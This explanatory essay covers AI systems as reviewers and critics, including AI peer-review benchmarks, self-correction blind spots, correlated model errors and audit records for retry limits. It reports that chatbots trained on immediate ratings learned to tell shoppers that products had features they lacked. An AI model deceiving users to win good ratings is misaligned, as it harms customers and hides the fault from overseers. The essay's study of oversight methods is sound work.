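How much the assistant helps a reviewer depends largely on what it shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI-written sentences. People relied too much on an AI fact-checker when it showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations helped them on sentences where the AI's verdict was right and did no harm where it was wrong, but this benefit disappeared as people gained practice. By the same logic, a list of every address on the invoice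 site and who can open each one might help the engineer more than a message that the page is secure.

AI systems can also do the whole review. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent scientific papers. The errors ranged from small changes in a number to a reversal of what a cited paper had concluded. The table shows what share of the errors in the astrophysics papers each of five systems found. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with tools for checking claims.

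| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Maths | Other | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |

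Claude Code found twice as many errors with detailed instructions as with a short request, although the model and tools were the same. With the short request it only read the paper and replied, while with the detailed instructions it wrote programs to check the calculations. Errors about cited papers were the hardest to find, because a reader often can't recognise a misquotation without opening the source. Skepthical always retrieves the source, but Claude Code never did, although it could have.

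The best reviewer found 81% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. The benchmark covers only errors with a definite location and leaves out problems such as missing controls, so it gives little idea of how well these systems would notice an omission like the missing access check.

On unaltered papers, fewer than 10% of a typical reviewing system's comments were clearly wrong. Comments about mathematics were wrong more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

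How much a false alarm matters depends on what the loop does with flagged pages. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pages have a hidden harm, and a critic flags 80% of harmful pages and 10% of harmless ones. It flags 16 harmful pages and 98 harmless ones, so a person who investigates every flag spends most of her time on harmless pages. But if the loop discards flagged pages and draws new ones, the rate of hidden harm falls from 2% to 0.45%, and the company needs only about 13% more attempts. If the loop revises flagged pages instead, a false alarm can damage good work, as happened to three of the right answers in Tanveer's experiment on maths problems.

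The critic also uses computing power. In that experiment, Tanveer found that the useful outside reviewer raised the average number of tokens per problem from 668 to 3,511. The weakest reviewer doubled the number without changing any answers.

AI reviewers do worse when there is no definite error to find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how often models agree with experienced researchers' preferences between two proposals for AI safety research. It keeps only the 92 pairs on which the researchers had a strong preference after discussion. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and most models did not clearly beat that. A higher score would not guarantee sound judgement, because a model that always agreed with the researchers would share any mistakes common among them.

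### Blind spots that critic and author share

Language models often overlook errors in their own work that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this by presenting errors as the model's own output and as someone else's. Across fourteen open models, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning that models were about two thirds less likely to correct an error when it appeared in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could evidently correct most of these errors. An engineer could get more errors corrected by pasting the page into a new session and presenting it as a colleague's work.

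A new session won't help if the critic has inherited the fault it is looking for. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a newsletter, summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues in which one model had a fixation on Italian food and another on military submarines. The researchers turned each model into a checker that interprets other models' internal activity. Each checker tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other model's.

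Using a critic from another developer should help, though perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models are especially likely to make the same mistakes if they come from the same developer or if each is accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar errors.

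People's mistakes are less correlated with a model's than another model's mistakes are, but they are far from independent. In the data from Shi and colleagues, errors by people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Sonnet and the unassisted people were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

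### Judging after the consequences

A reviewer can also wait to see what happens before giving her verdict. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which ones have it. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends. When the researchers trained small models this way with simulated shoppers, ratings rose while the shoppers' purchases got worse. The chatbots had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked.

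The researchers' alternative is hindsight simulation. An AI model simulates the purchase and whether the product met the shopper's requirement, and the simulated shopper gives a rating only after learning the outcome. The researchers then had 200 people use a chatbot trained in one of the two ways.

| Result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
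| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The actual value is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Ratings given before the outcome hardly differed between the chatbots, so a company that collected only these early ratings would not have known which chatbot was misleading its customers.

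Hindsight helps because an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, which the chatbot can influence. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate.

But a simulation reveals only the consequences it includes. If the engineer's company simulated only honest customers downloading their own invoices, everyone would be satisfied. To expose the flaw, the simulation would need a customer who changes a digit in the address, and the engineer had not thought of that. In the shopping study, the researchers knew in advance which facts the chatbot might misrepresent. They acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptive simulations.

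Real outcomes can include harms that nobody foresaw, but they arrive late, when somebody may already have suffered. The company can use them to improve later work only if it can trace a leak back to the page, the model and the review that let it through.

### Limits, records and handing work over

A limit on retries works only if somebody counts them. An engineer whose third attempt fails can open a new session, reword her request and restart the count. If a later attempt is accepted, the output will look the same as if it had passed the first time. The count therefore has to include attempts from every session spent on the task, and the record should include each attempt, the verdict and the reason for it.

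An auditor can use such a record to decide where to look for harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 731 results pass within ten attempts, and 200 of those results are flawed. If she checks 100 of the 731 at random, she will find about 27 flawed ones. If she picks her 100 from those that passed on the fourth to tenth attempts, she will find about 69. She still needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate, so it would be sensible to divide her time between the two samples.

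Rejected items need checking too, especially when an AI critic reports faults and another step removes the doubtful reports. Kwon points out that the error rate for such a system covers only the reports it kept. Removing more doubtful reports can therefore lower the error rate even when some of them describe real faults. The instructions for one automated code reviewer, a widely used type of tool, state that deleting a correct comment "silently destroys a real finding", but Kwon found that the tool keeps no list or count of what it deletes.

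When the attempts run out, the company can hand the task to a person. In the example of 1,000 tasks, raising the limit from three attempts to ten leaves that person 176 fewer tasks but lets through another 122 flawed results. If each task takes the person an hour and their work is sound, the higher limit saves about an hour and a half of their time for each additional flawed result. Stopping at three is cheaper if the average flawed result does more damage than that time is worth.

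Repeated rejections show that the AI is struggling with a task, but a person who takes it over may not do better. Jain and colleagues found that people did do better on the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so using people's answers raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people had search results and quotations to help them, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's, and on average the result was 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. Perfect choices would have gained more than ten points.

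If nobody available can do the task reliably, the company has to abandon it and loses the value of the finished work, even when one more attempt might have succeeded. A limit on attempts can also weaken the review. If managers treat an unfinished task as the engineer's failure, she has a reason to accept a doubtful page on her last attempt.
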